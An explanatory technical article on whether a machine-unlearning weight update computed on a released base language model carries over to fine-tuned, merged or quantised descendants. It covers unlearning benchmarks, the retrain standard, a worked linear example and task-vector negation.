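# Transferring an unlearning update from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants

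## What is an unlearning update, and what is a descendant model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer retains some of its training data. Most research on it considers one developer and one model, but the problem grows once the developer has published the model and other people have built on it.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) motivates unlearning with the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Suppose a company trains a language model on a crawl of the web that includes this article, then releases the model for anyone to download. A year later the person invokes the right to be forgotten, and the company alters its model until it can no longer answer questions about them. By then thousands of people have downloaded the original model, trained it further for their own purposes and put the results to use, and their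 copies still answer those questions.

The company can't retrain the copies because it doesn't control them, but it could publish the change it made to its own model. A model is a long list of numbers, so the change is also a list of numbers, and anyone with a compatible copy can add the change to it. Whether the copy then forgets as well is mostly untested.

Thousands of copies is a modest figure for a popular model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public repository of models (the Hub), reports that the Hub had more than 2 million public models in 2025. By August 2026 it had counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). The Hub count excludes copies that their makers never uploaded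 there.

### How unlearning changes the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it multiplies its input by, layer after layer, to compute a probability for each possible next word. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the word that actually comes next. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of an already trained model and usually uses a smaller, more specialised dataset.

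An unlearning method needs two datasets. The forget set holds the data, or examples of the behaviour, that the model should forget. The retain set holds data on which its behaviour should stay the same. Neither is easy to assemble. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about an entity, such as a person or a book. For an entity, the developer usually has to build the forget set from texts about it, and must also deal with what the model knows about related entities.

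When the developer knows which data to remove, the retain set can be the rest of the training data. But developers often do not know which documents gave a model a broader capability, as McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. In that case, the retain set is a sample of the uses the developer wants to protect.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. It does nothing to protect the rest of the model. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to try to stop GPT-2 Large, an older language model, from producing toxic text. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to zero, but only because the model had lost its general language ability. Its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text (roughly, how badly it predicts the next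 word) rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

The usual remedy is a penalty for damage on the retain set. In the version that Maini and colleagues call gradient difference, training lowers the quantity

$$L_{\text{diff}}(w) = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the average loss, $S_F$ for the forget set and $S_R$ for the retain set. With a step size $\eta$, one plain gradient step is

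$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla L(S_F, w) - \eta \nabla L(S_R, w).$$

The middle term moves the model away from fitting the forget set, and the last term moves it back towards good predictions on the retain set. The developer stops after some number of steps and keeps the resulting weights.

Later methods handle this trade-off differently. Many replace the retain loss with a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities from those of the original model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead push the model's internal activations away from their old values on hazardous text and hold them in place on harmless text. McKinney and colleagues compute a few large steps, each shaped by an estimate of which weight changes would disturb the retain set most.

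All of these methods start from one set of weights and end with another, so the result can always be written as a difference. Call the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$. The unlearning update is

$$u = \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

and the fine-tuning change of a descendant, meaning any model derived from the base model, is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{descendant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

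Suppose a base model had only three weights, (0.50, −1.20, 0.30), and unlearning changed them to (0.48, −1.20, 0.35). The unlearning update $u$ is the difference, (−0.02, 0, 0.05). If someone else fine-tuned the same base model to (0.55, −1.10, 0.30), that descendant's $\tau$ is (0.05, 0.10, 0). Ilharco and colleagues called differences like $\tau$ task vectors, and showed that adding, subtracting and scaling them can change what a model does. Transferring the unlearning update means adding $u$ to a descendant's weights.

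Rearranging the definition of $\tau$ gives the descendant's weights as $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$. Since $\theta_{\text{base}}$ encodes information about the person in the Wikipedia article, the descendant retains that information unless fine-tuning happened to overwrite it.

The update need not change the whole model. Li and colleagues found that changing three neighbouring layers was enough, and McKinney and colleagues altered only part of the network in layers 3 to 6 to unlearn hazardous knowledge. $u$ is exactly zero for all the parameters left unchanged.

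### Kinds of descendant

Each entry of $u$ specifies how much to change one weight. It makes sense for a descendant only if the descendant has a weight in the same position with much the same role. Such a model still has the base model's weight coordinates. An identical architecture is not enough, because if two networks with the same layout are trained from different random starts, weights in the same position will generally have different roles. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, similarly counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and then undergoes training, quantisation or merging, but not if it only shares the architecture or code.

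| Descendant | How it comes about | Does it keep the base model's weight coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Further training adjusts all the weights | Yes |
| Low-rank fine-tune | Training freezes the base weights and fits an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product adds to a chosen weight matrix | Yes, with the adapter separate or merged in |
| Merge | Someone combines the weights of several models, often by averaging | Yes, if all of them descend from the same base and the method keeps the layers in place |
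| Continued pretraining | Further training on a large body of general or specialist text | Yes, though the weights may have moved far; an enlarged vocabulary adds weights with no counterpart in the base |
| Quantised copy | Rounding stores each weight at low precision, for instance as one of 16 levels | In position yes, but the stored values are coarse and a small change may vanish in the rounding |
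| Pruned copy | Someone sets weights to zero or cuts out whole parts of the network | Yes if the zeros stay in place; after cutting, only for the parts that survive |
| Distilled student | A second network learns to imitate the outputs of the first | No, unless the student itself started from the base weights |

Real families mix these kinds. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the public descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on the Hub and found 146 over five generations. Thirteen of the base model's eighteen direct children were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. For a model several generations down, $\tau$ is the sum of the changes at each step, provided every step kept the coordinates.

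Public records give a provider limited help in working out which descendants an update could fit. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations to a base model: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), "finetune" covers full fine-tuning, training on human feedback and distillation, so a model with that label may have all of the base model's coordinates or none. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page where a maker would normally explain such details.

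### The tests

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, is one of two benchmarks that recur in unlearning experiments. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it "the de facto testbed" for language models. It has 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 made the authors up, so no model can have learned about them from other data. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors. Because models learn the invented facts through fine-tuning, the natural base model for a transfer experiment on TOFU is the one already fine-tuned on all 200 authors.

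Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles that second model. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, the test computes a truth ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{right answer, reworded} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}},$$

which is small when the model favours the truth. The rewording matters, because a model may have lost the exact sentence it memorised and still know the fact. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the spread of truth ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality. Below 0.05 the models are distinguishable by the usual convention. Near 1 the test finds no difference, which is weaker than proof that none exists.

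Model utility, the other TOFU score, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one measurement near zero brings the whole score close to zero. In the hardest setting, where Llama-2-7B must forget 20 authors, McKinney and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.0003 and a utility of 0.07 for gradient difference. Their own method scores 0.85 and 0.57. The model that was never trained on the forgotten authors has a utility of 0.61.

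WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, tests for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Experimenters usually also report MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with the same 25% floor, to check whether the model has lost other knowledge. Li and colleagues lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the security questions, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. The security score started only about 18 points above the floor. Although the MMLU average fell only slightly, scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, dropped sharply.

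WMDP has no counterpart to TOFU's second model, because nobody has a version of Zephyr trained without text about pathogens. A score near 25% therefore shows that the model no longer reliably picks the right answers, but not how it compares with a model that never learned them. McKinney and colleagues, who also use WMDP, call driving models towards random guessing a poor proxy for the quality of unlearning. All the scores above come from models that went through unlearning directly, not from descendants that received an update made for another model.

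Membership inference is a narrower test in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs, often its loss on a given text, whether that text was in the training data. If unlearning has worked, the attacker should do no better on the forget set than on similar texts that the model never saw.

### Transfer and durability

In the opening case, the copies were fine-tuned before the company unlearned anything. The problem of transfer is whether an update computed on the base model still works when applied to each copy's fine-tuned weights.

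Durability concerns the opposite order of events, where the developer unlearns first and somebody fine-tunes the unlearned model afterwards. That fine-tuning often brings the forgotten knowledge back. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B for only 200 steps, the models regained nearly all of their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. For two older unlearning methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore it.

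A bad result on durability does not imply that transfer will fail. Fine-tuning after unlearning can reverse $u$ step by step, but in transfer the descendant receives $u$ after its fine-tuning, so there is no later training that could undo it. Transfer instead risks a mismatch, because the provider computed $u$ for weights that the descendant no longer has.

The two problems are easy to confuse because McKinney and colleagues treat them together. Their recipe for transfer is written for a fine-tune of the original base model, but the accuracies they plot come from models that they unlearned, fine-tuned, and then gave the same update again. Unlike the copies in the opening case, those models had already contained the update once. If a holder (anyone who controls a descendant's weights) adds the update successfully and then trains the model on new data, they have a durability problem from that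 point on.

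## What should a descendant look like after the deletion?

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned the company's original model to answer patients' questions and then adds the company's unlearning update to its copy. The copy stops answering questions about the person in the Wikipedia article. Whether that is enough depends on what the deletion was meant to achieve.

The aim may be suppression, which means making the forgotten outputs unlikely, regardless of what remains in the weights. A low WMDP score shows suppression. A stricter aim is the retrain standard, which requires an unlearned model to behave like one never trained on the forget set. TOFU's forget quality metric tests this. A model can suppress an answer and still fail the retrain standard, for instance by giving the correct answer a much lower probability than a model never trained on it would.

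### The counterfactual descendant

The retrain standard predates language-model unlearning. *Making AI Forget You* (2019), an early framework for data deletion, notes that for many standard models only retraining from scratch removes a person's data completely. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) distinguished a strict version of the standard, under which everything the training algorithm stores must be statistically indistinguishable from what retraining would have left, from a looser one that applies only to the output outsiders observe. They found more efficient deletion algorithms for the looser version, though only for convex models, a simple class in which training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When anyone can download a model, outsiders can observe its weights too, so comparing only its answers with those of a retrained model is looser than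 either version.

Research on language models usually compares behaviour. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the distance between an unlearned model $\theta_u$ and a retrained model $\theta_r$ as the average squared difference between their predictions on $m$ test inputs:

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

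The unlearned model meets the standard if this distance is at most some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

For a descendant, the comparison needs one more step. The provider would retrain the base model without the forget set, and the holder would then repeat the same fine-tuning from the retrained base. The result is the counterfactual descendant, the model the holder would have had if the forget set had never been in the base model's training data. Write $T(\theta)$ for the weights that the holder's fine-tuning produces when it starts from $\theta$. The existing descendant is $T(\theta_{\text{base}})$ and the counterfactual descendant is $T(\theta_{\text{retrained}})$. Under the retrain standard, transfer succeeds if

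$$T(\theta_{\text{base}}) + u \quad \text{behaves like} \quad T(\theta_{\text{retrained}}).$$

Few people can afford to build a counterfactual descendant of a large language model, which means retraining the base model without the deleted data and then fine-tuning it, but doing so is feasible for smaller image models. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) used the same procedure to learn which source classes help a target task. It trained many image models with random subsets of the source classes left out, then fine-tuned each one on a target task.

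Even with unlimited computing power, the target is a range of models, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019) notes that repeated retraining on the same dataset yields slightly different models. Lanyon et al. (2025) therefore plot the accuracy of retrained image classifiers as a spread over eleven training seeds, and recommend testing unlearning methods over several seeds as well. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) instead fixes the random choices, so that deleting some data has one definite outcome. For a descendant, both the retraining and the fine-tuning contribute randomness. A fair test would check whether the updated copy falls within the spread of counterfactual descendants, rather than whether it matches one of them.

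Suppression and the retrain standard can also require different outcomes. Suppose the hospital's fine-tuning data included a news archive that mentions the same person. The counterfactual descendant would learn about them from the archive, so the retrain standard, applied to the company's deletion alone, allows the copy to keep answering questions about them, while suppression does not. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) proves a similar result for a different kind of property, showing that a fine-tuned model does not necessarily inherit a statistical independence constraint on the upstream model and can even reverse it. The person would have to make a separate request to get the hospital to remove what its own archive contributed.

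The case is harder if the hospital used the original model to write some of its fine-tuning examples. Repeating "the same fine-tuning" would then put the base model's knowledge back into the counterfactual descendant, so someone would have to decide whether those examples belong in the forget set.

Meeting the retrain standard can also make the holder's model perform worse. *MUSCLE*, a paper from Apple, compared models fine-tuned in the same way on successive versions of a base model, and found that the newer models got some questions wrong that the older ones had got right. Those updates were new model versions, not deletions, but a counterfactual descendant could also lose some correct answers. If it did, a transferred update that preserved all of the hospital model's correct answers would fail the retrain standard, although the hospital would probably prefer it.

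### When an upstream deletion matters downstream

If retraining the base would barely change a descendant, there may be little reason to repeat its fine-tuning. Struckman (2025) studied this question for image classifiers in *When Should Model Updates Propagate?*, a master's thesis at MIT. She considered upstream models retrained after data deletions and the models that others fine-tune from them, with dog breed and aircraft manufacturer recognition as the downstream tasks. She studied the counterfactual descendant itself and did not add an unlearning update to an existing classifier.

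Struckman found that some deletions affected the downstream classifier much more than others, and that the effect depended strongly on how the deleted data related to the downstream task. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* had suggested a similar pattern, though as a reason for its choice of experiment rather than as a result. It said that removing one dog breed from the source data might have a negligible impact, while removing all the dog classes might significantly change the features a downstream model learns.

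Struckman tried to predict which deletions matter using simple performance measures (accuracy and F1, a score that combines missed cases with false alarms), the divergence between models' outputs, and the similarity of their embeddings (the lists of numbers a network computes to represent each image). None was an adequate predictor on its own.

The way these measures work suggests some reasons. Accuracy only counts right answers, so two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the images if they get different images wrong. F1 is also computed from totals, so it can hide the same kind of disagreement. Output divergence rises when a model becomes more or less confident, even if no decision changes, and a large value may come from images that have little to do with the downstream task. The average similarity between embeddings can stay high while two breeds that were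 easy to separate move closer together.

Struckman proposed a measure based on Gaussian mixtures, which describe a cloud of embeddings as several bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre and spread. Comparing mixtures can reveal changes in the cloud's shape that comparing single averages would miss. She reports that the measure had high accuracy and recall in identifying which deletions called for downstream retraining, without access to the retrained downstream models. She tested it in a controlled setting with two image tasks, so a provider would need further evidence before relying on it for chatbots.

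Someone may be entitled to a deletion even when it doesn't matter for the descendant's task. A classifier of aircraft manufacturers may perform identically after the provider deletes somebody's holiday photographs from the base model's training data, but the existing classifier could still carry traces of those photographs that a membership inference attack would detect. The problem is more obvious with a language model, because a user can ask the hospital's chatbot about the person directly, even if that person has nothing to do with medicine.

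It may still be easier to remove data from a narrow descendant than from its base. *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (2024) studies topic models, which represent documents as mixtures of subjects, with a small linear layer fine-tuned on top for a specific task. It proves that unlearning pretraining data is easier from the fine-tuned model, and possible without modifying the base. That result depends on the simple structure of the topic model and the linear layer, whereas a fine-tuned chatbot exposes far more of its base.

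### A case with an exact answer

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the counterfactual descendant and compare it with the result of transfer. Yu and colleagues describe training in stages, where each stage fits a new dataset while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started. With inputs $X$, labels $y$, previous weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ and penalty strength $\mu$, a stage minimises

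$$\lVert X\theta - y \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2,$$

and its exact solution is

$$\theta = (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}(X^\top y + \mu\,\theta_{\text{prev}}).$$

What follows is a derivation from this equation, not a result that Yu and colleagues state. Treat the holder's fine-tuning as one such stage, with the base model as $\theta_{\text{prev}}$. If retraining without the forget set moves the base by $\delta$, then $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ becomes $\theta_{\text{prev}} + \delta$. The term with the labels stays the same, so the correct descendant moves by

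$$\mu (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}\delta.$$

Transfer would add $\delta$ itself.

Take a model with two weights and a single fine-tuning example, with input (3, 0) and label 9. Let $\mu = 1$. The base weights are (1, 1), and retraining moves them to (2, 2), so $\delta = (1, 1)$. The matrix $X^\top X + \mu I$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the correct move for the fine-tuned weights is (0.1, 1).

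| Model | Weights | Prediction for (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Retrained base | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Descendant | (2.8, 1) | 8.4 |
| Counterfactual descendant | (2.9, 2) | 8.7 |
| Descendant with $\delta$ added | (3.8, 2) | 11.4 |

Adding $\delta$ unchanged overshoots the correct weights by (0.9, 0), which raises the prediction on the fine-tuning input by 2.7. Fine-tuning pulls the first weight most of the way to the value that fits the label, whether it starts from the original base or the retrained one, so little of the change in that weight should carry over. The fine-tuning input has a zero in the second position, so fine-tuning doesn't change the second weight, and the full change in that weight should carry over.

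How much this error affects forgetting depends on the forgotten input. For an input of (0, 1), the counterfactual descendant and the descendant with $\delta$ added both predict 2, so transfer reproduces the deletion exactly and damages only the holder's own task. For (1, 1), which overlaps with the fine-tuning input, the descendant predicts 3.8 before the update and 5.8 after $\delta$ is added, while the counterfactual descendant predicts 4.9, so transfer moves the prediction in the right direction but too far.

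In general, the error from adding $\delta$ is

$$(X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1} X^\top X\,\delta,$$

which is zero exactly when $X\delta = 0$, meaning that the original and the retrained base give the same predictions on the holder's fine-tuning inputs. Lighter fine-tuning also makes the error smaller. With $\mu = 81$ in the example, the correct move is (0.9, 1) and the overshoot on the fine-tuning input is only 0.3. Further stages make it larger: if someone fine-tunes the descendant again on the same input with $\mu = 1$, the correct move for that second-generation model is (0.01, 1).

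The labels do not appear in the formula, so in the linear case the holder could correct $\delta$ with only the fine-tuning inputs and $\mu$. Language models have no such exact formula. Their fine-tuning usually stops early and has no explicit penalty of this form, and their predictions do not change linearly with the weights. An actual unlearning update also only approximates the $\delta$ that retraining would produce, which adds further error. A later section covers how a real descendant's fine-tuning interferes with the update. Still, the linear case shows that a perfect update for the base is not necessarily perfect for every descendant.

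### Models with different training histories

A holder who had the forget set could run the unlearning method directly on the descendant instead of transferring an update. Yu and colleagues show why this may also fail to meet the retrain standard. They consider local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, and two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders.

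Let $\Delta_0$ be the initial difference between the two models' weights. Both go through gradient ascent on a forget set with $k$ inputs $X_U$ and step size $\eta$. The forget labels enter both updates in the same way and cancel when one subtracts one model from the other, so after $t$ steps the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t} \Delta_0.$$

Each step multiplies the part of the gap along the forget inputs by a number above one. If the forget set is the single input (1, 0), $\eta$ is 0.05 and the initial gap is (0.2, 0.5), the first entry grows by 10% per step, from 0.2 to 0.52 after ten steps and 23.5 after fifty, while the second stays at 0.5.

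The theorem turns this growth in the weights into a growing difference in behaviour. After enough steps,

$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)}, \theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big) \ge \frac{\sigma_U^2 \lVert P_U\Delta_0 \rVert^2}{4m}(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}.$$

Here $P_U\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial gap along the forget inputs, $\sigma_U$ measures how visible that part is on the test inputs, and $\rho_\star$ is a positive growth rate. The proof assumes the data come from continuous distributions, which makes all three nonzero with probability one, and that there are at least as many test inputs as forget inputs. Once the two models are far enough apart, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

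At least one of the unlearned models must eventually miss its target even if the models don't share one and each is compared with its own counterfactual version, retrained in its own order. Those two versions are a fixed distance apart, while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. A more serious limit is that gradient ascent on a squared loss never settles and, if run for long enough, will normally drive even a single model arbitrarily far from any sensible target. Developers therefore stop early, and the theorem leaves open how much the training order matters by then.

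Transfer treats the gap differently. If two descendants $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ receive the same fixed vector,

$$(\theta_1 + u) - (\theta_2 + u) = \theta_1 - \theta_2,$$

so the gap between their weights neither grows nor shrinks. In a linear model the gap between their predictions stays the same too, though in a neural network it can change.

A stable gap does not guarantee that the descendants meet the retrain standard, because the correct gap may be different. In the worked example, the lightly fine-tuned descendant ($\mu = 81$) should move by (0.9, 1) and the heavily fine-tuned one ($\mu = 1$) by (0.1, 1). The gap between them should therefore change by (0.8, 0), so no single vector can be correct for both.

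Yu and colleagues then tested whether training history matters for language models within a small number of unlearning steps. They fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: general instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three stages kept the same order, but the refusals could come first, second, third or last, which gave four versions of each model. The researchers then used the same procedure on every version to unlearn the refusals, which stood in for any dataset a developer might want to remove.

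The experiment used three local methods. Besides gradient ascent, there was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of a forget-set answer relative to the original model and pushes less as the answer becomes unlikely, and SimNPO, a variant that needs no reference to the original model. The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it, so higher means more forgetting. After one epoch (one pass through the forget set) of gradient ascent the scores were:

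| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The two largest models used a smaller step size, so scores can be meaningfully compared only down each column. Models that had learned the refusals last forgot them least, and for Qwen 14B the refusals even became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They report one exception among the fifteen combinations of model and method, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO, but their scores show a second, Qwen 14B with SimNPO.

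Damage to other abilities also depended on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed between the best and worst orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B. A model's behaviour beforehand was not a reliable guide, since for Llama 1B and 8B, two versions that began with nearly identical predictions diverged during unlearning. Because of the cost, the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B, using four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily.

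Suppression also depended on training history. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers, using all six possible orders of the three response types. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. Both wordings became less likely in the two orders that had started with the targeted one, but only the targeted wording did in the other four. A holder who tested only the exact phrasing in the forget set would have missed this difference.

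These experiments reran an unlearning method on each model and never added one model's update to another. The forget set also entered during fine-tuning, whereas in the opening case it was already in the base. The nearest match is the version that learned the refusals first and then trained on other things. If the recency effect carries over, it could matter for transfer experiments on TOFU, where the base model has just learned the authors it is supposed to forget. An update strong enough for that base might be stronger than its descendants need, but the experiments do not test this.

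Yu and colleagues also did not train a model without the refusals for comparison. They argue instead that if versions with different histories end up behaving differently, they cannot all match one retrained model. This divergence shows that the method's outcome depends on history, but not how far any version was from the model its own history would have produced without the refusals.

Their claim also does not cover unlearning that uses information about the retain set, training procedures designed from the start to make later unlearning possible, or certified methods that assume more access to the model or data. The first group includes gradient difference and the method of McKinney and colleagues, among others that a provider would be likely to use. For updates made with any of these methods, the theorem gives no reason to think that the provider must miss the retrain standard on its own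 base model. But once the provider publishes the update as a fixed list of numbers, every descendant gets the same update, regardless of its training history.

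## How is the update added to a descendant's weights?

A holder can apply the provider's update with simple arithmetic and no training. The patched weights are

$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = \theta_{\text{descendant}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{descendant}} + \alpha u,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number that scales the update. At $\alpha = 0$ the descendant stays as it was, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the full change that made the base forget.

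Model files divide the weights into tensors, which are named arrays that each hold the numbers for one part of a layer. The hospital in the earlier example would work through them in order:

1. Load the tensor with the same name from the original base, the unlearned base and the hospital's copy, and check that all three have the same shape.
2. Subtract the original base's tensor from the unlearned base's tensor.
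3. Multiply the difference by $\alpha$ and add it to the copy's tensor.
4. After the last tensor, test the new model on validation data (examples held back from training), and repeat with other values of $\alpha$.

If the company publishes $u$ itself, the hospital can skip the subtraction, but the download is still large because a task vector is the same size as the pretrained model (*Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, 2025). For a model with 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes. A later section covers low-rank updates, which take up far less space.

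Rounding can erase small changes. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. If the hospital adds 0.003 to a weight of 1 and saves the result in this format, it rounds back to 1. Scaling the update down with a small $\alpha$ makes this more likely.

### Patching the copy or moving the fine-tune

The descendant's weights are $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$, so at $\alpha = 1$

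$$\theta_{\text{descendant}} + u = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + u = \theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \tau.$$

Adding the unlearning update to the fine-tuned copy therefore gives the same model as adding the fine-tuning change to the unlearned base. In the three-weight example from the first section, the descendant is (0.55, −1.10, 0.30) and $u$ is (−0.02, 0, 0.05), so their sum is (0.53, −1.10, 0.35). Adding $\tau$, (0.05, 0.10, 0), to the unlearned base, (0.48, −1.20, 0.35), gives the same three numbers. For other values of $\alpha$, the result is the same as adding $\tau$ to a partly unlearned base, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha u$.

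The second calculation adds the original $\tau$ to the unlearned base. If the hospital instead trained again from that base, its data would produce a different $\tau$, as in the earlier linear example. Training again takes more compute, but it lets the fine-tune adapt to the new starting point.

The equivalence means that an experiment that adds an existing fine-tuning change to an unlearned base also tests transfer, even if the researchers describe it differently. It also means that someone who has only the finished weights can add $u$ to them, while someone who stores $\tau$ separately can add it to the unlearned base.

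### Where the update comes from

The provider can obtain $u$ by running one of the unlearning methods described earlier and subtracting the original base from the result. The alternative is to train a copy of the base on the forget set in the ordinary way, so that it gets better at the material, and then reverse the change:

$$\tau_F = \theta_{\text{trained on forget set}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad u = -\tau_F.$$

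If training on the forget set raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the negated task vector lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47. The idea is that if moving the weights one way improves the model at a task, moving them the opposite way should make it worse at that task and affect little else.

The method comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who tested it on CLIP models. These models classify an image by matching it to text labels. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of eight datasets at a time, including car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The target score is the average accuracy on the eight datasets, and the control score is accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The three columns are CLIP models of increasing capability, and each cell gives target then control accuracy in percent.

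| Edit | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 / 63.4 | 55.2 / 68.3 | 64.8 / 75.5 |
| Negated task vector | 24.0 / 60.9 | 21.3 / 65.4 | 19.0 / 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 45.7 / 61.5 | 53.1 / 66.0 | 60.9 / 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 3.9 / 16.3 |

For ViT-L/14, the negated and random vectors reduced control accuracy by the same amount, but the negated vector reduced target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random one by only 3.9. The drop in target accuracy therefore depended far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

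Control accuracy fell only slightly, partly because of how the researchers chose the scaling coefficient, which plays the same role as $\alpha$. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one at which the model still had at least 95% of its original control accuracy. The drop in target accuracy within that limit is therefore the useful result.

Subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments also worked on GPT-2 Large, whereas gradient ascent had destroyed that model's language ability. The subtraction cut the share of toxic outputs to 0.8%, a sixth of the original figure, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.5. The effect was weaker in smaller models, with toxic outputs falling from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

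ViT-L/14's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. These results show suppression, because the model must still distinguish the digits to some extent to be wrong that consistently. A model that had never learned the digits should score near chance, so a strong negated vector can overshoot the retrain standard.

Other researchers have used the same idea against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) describes fine-tuning a CLIP model on a small set of triggered examples and subtracting the resulting "trigger vector". *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, 2025) reports nearly eliminating backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy and without access to a forget set. Backdoors are unusually easy to separate from a model's other behaviour, though,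 and knowledge of a person's biography may share more weights with knowledge the model should keep.

Negation works less well when the model already knows the target well. Ilharco and colleagues found that the less a model improved when they fine-tuned it on a task, the less its accuracy fell when they subtracted the resulting vector. For example, forgetting was less effective for recognising celebrities' faces, where fine-tuning had brought only small gains. A model that can already recite an article about someone has little left to learn from it, so fine-tuning on that article would probably produce a vector that poorly represents what to remove.

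For such cases they recommend a vector made with gradient ascent. Applying the full gradient-ascent change ruins the model, but applying only part of it gave a better balance between target and control accuracy than negated vectors did. In the transfer formula, this means taking $u$ from an unlearned checkpoint and setting $\alpha$ below 1.

### How much the training settings matter

When a provider subtracts a task vector, how much the model forgets depends on the learning rate, number of training steps and other settings of the fine-tuning run that produced the vector. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) made vectors for the same forget sets with different settings and found that accuracy on a forget set after subtraction varied by up to 15 percentage points. Models tended to forget less with settings that preserved performance on the retain set.

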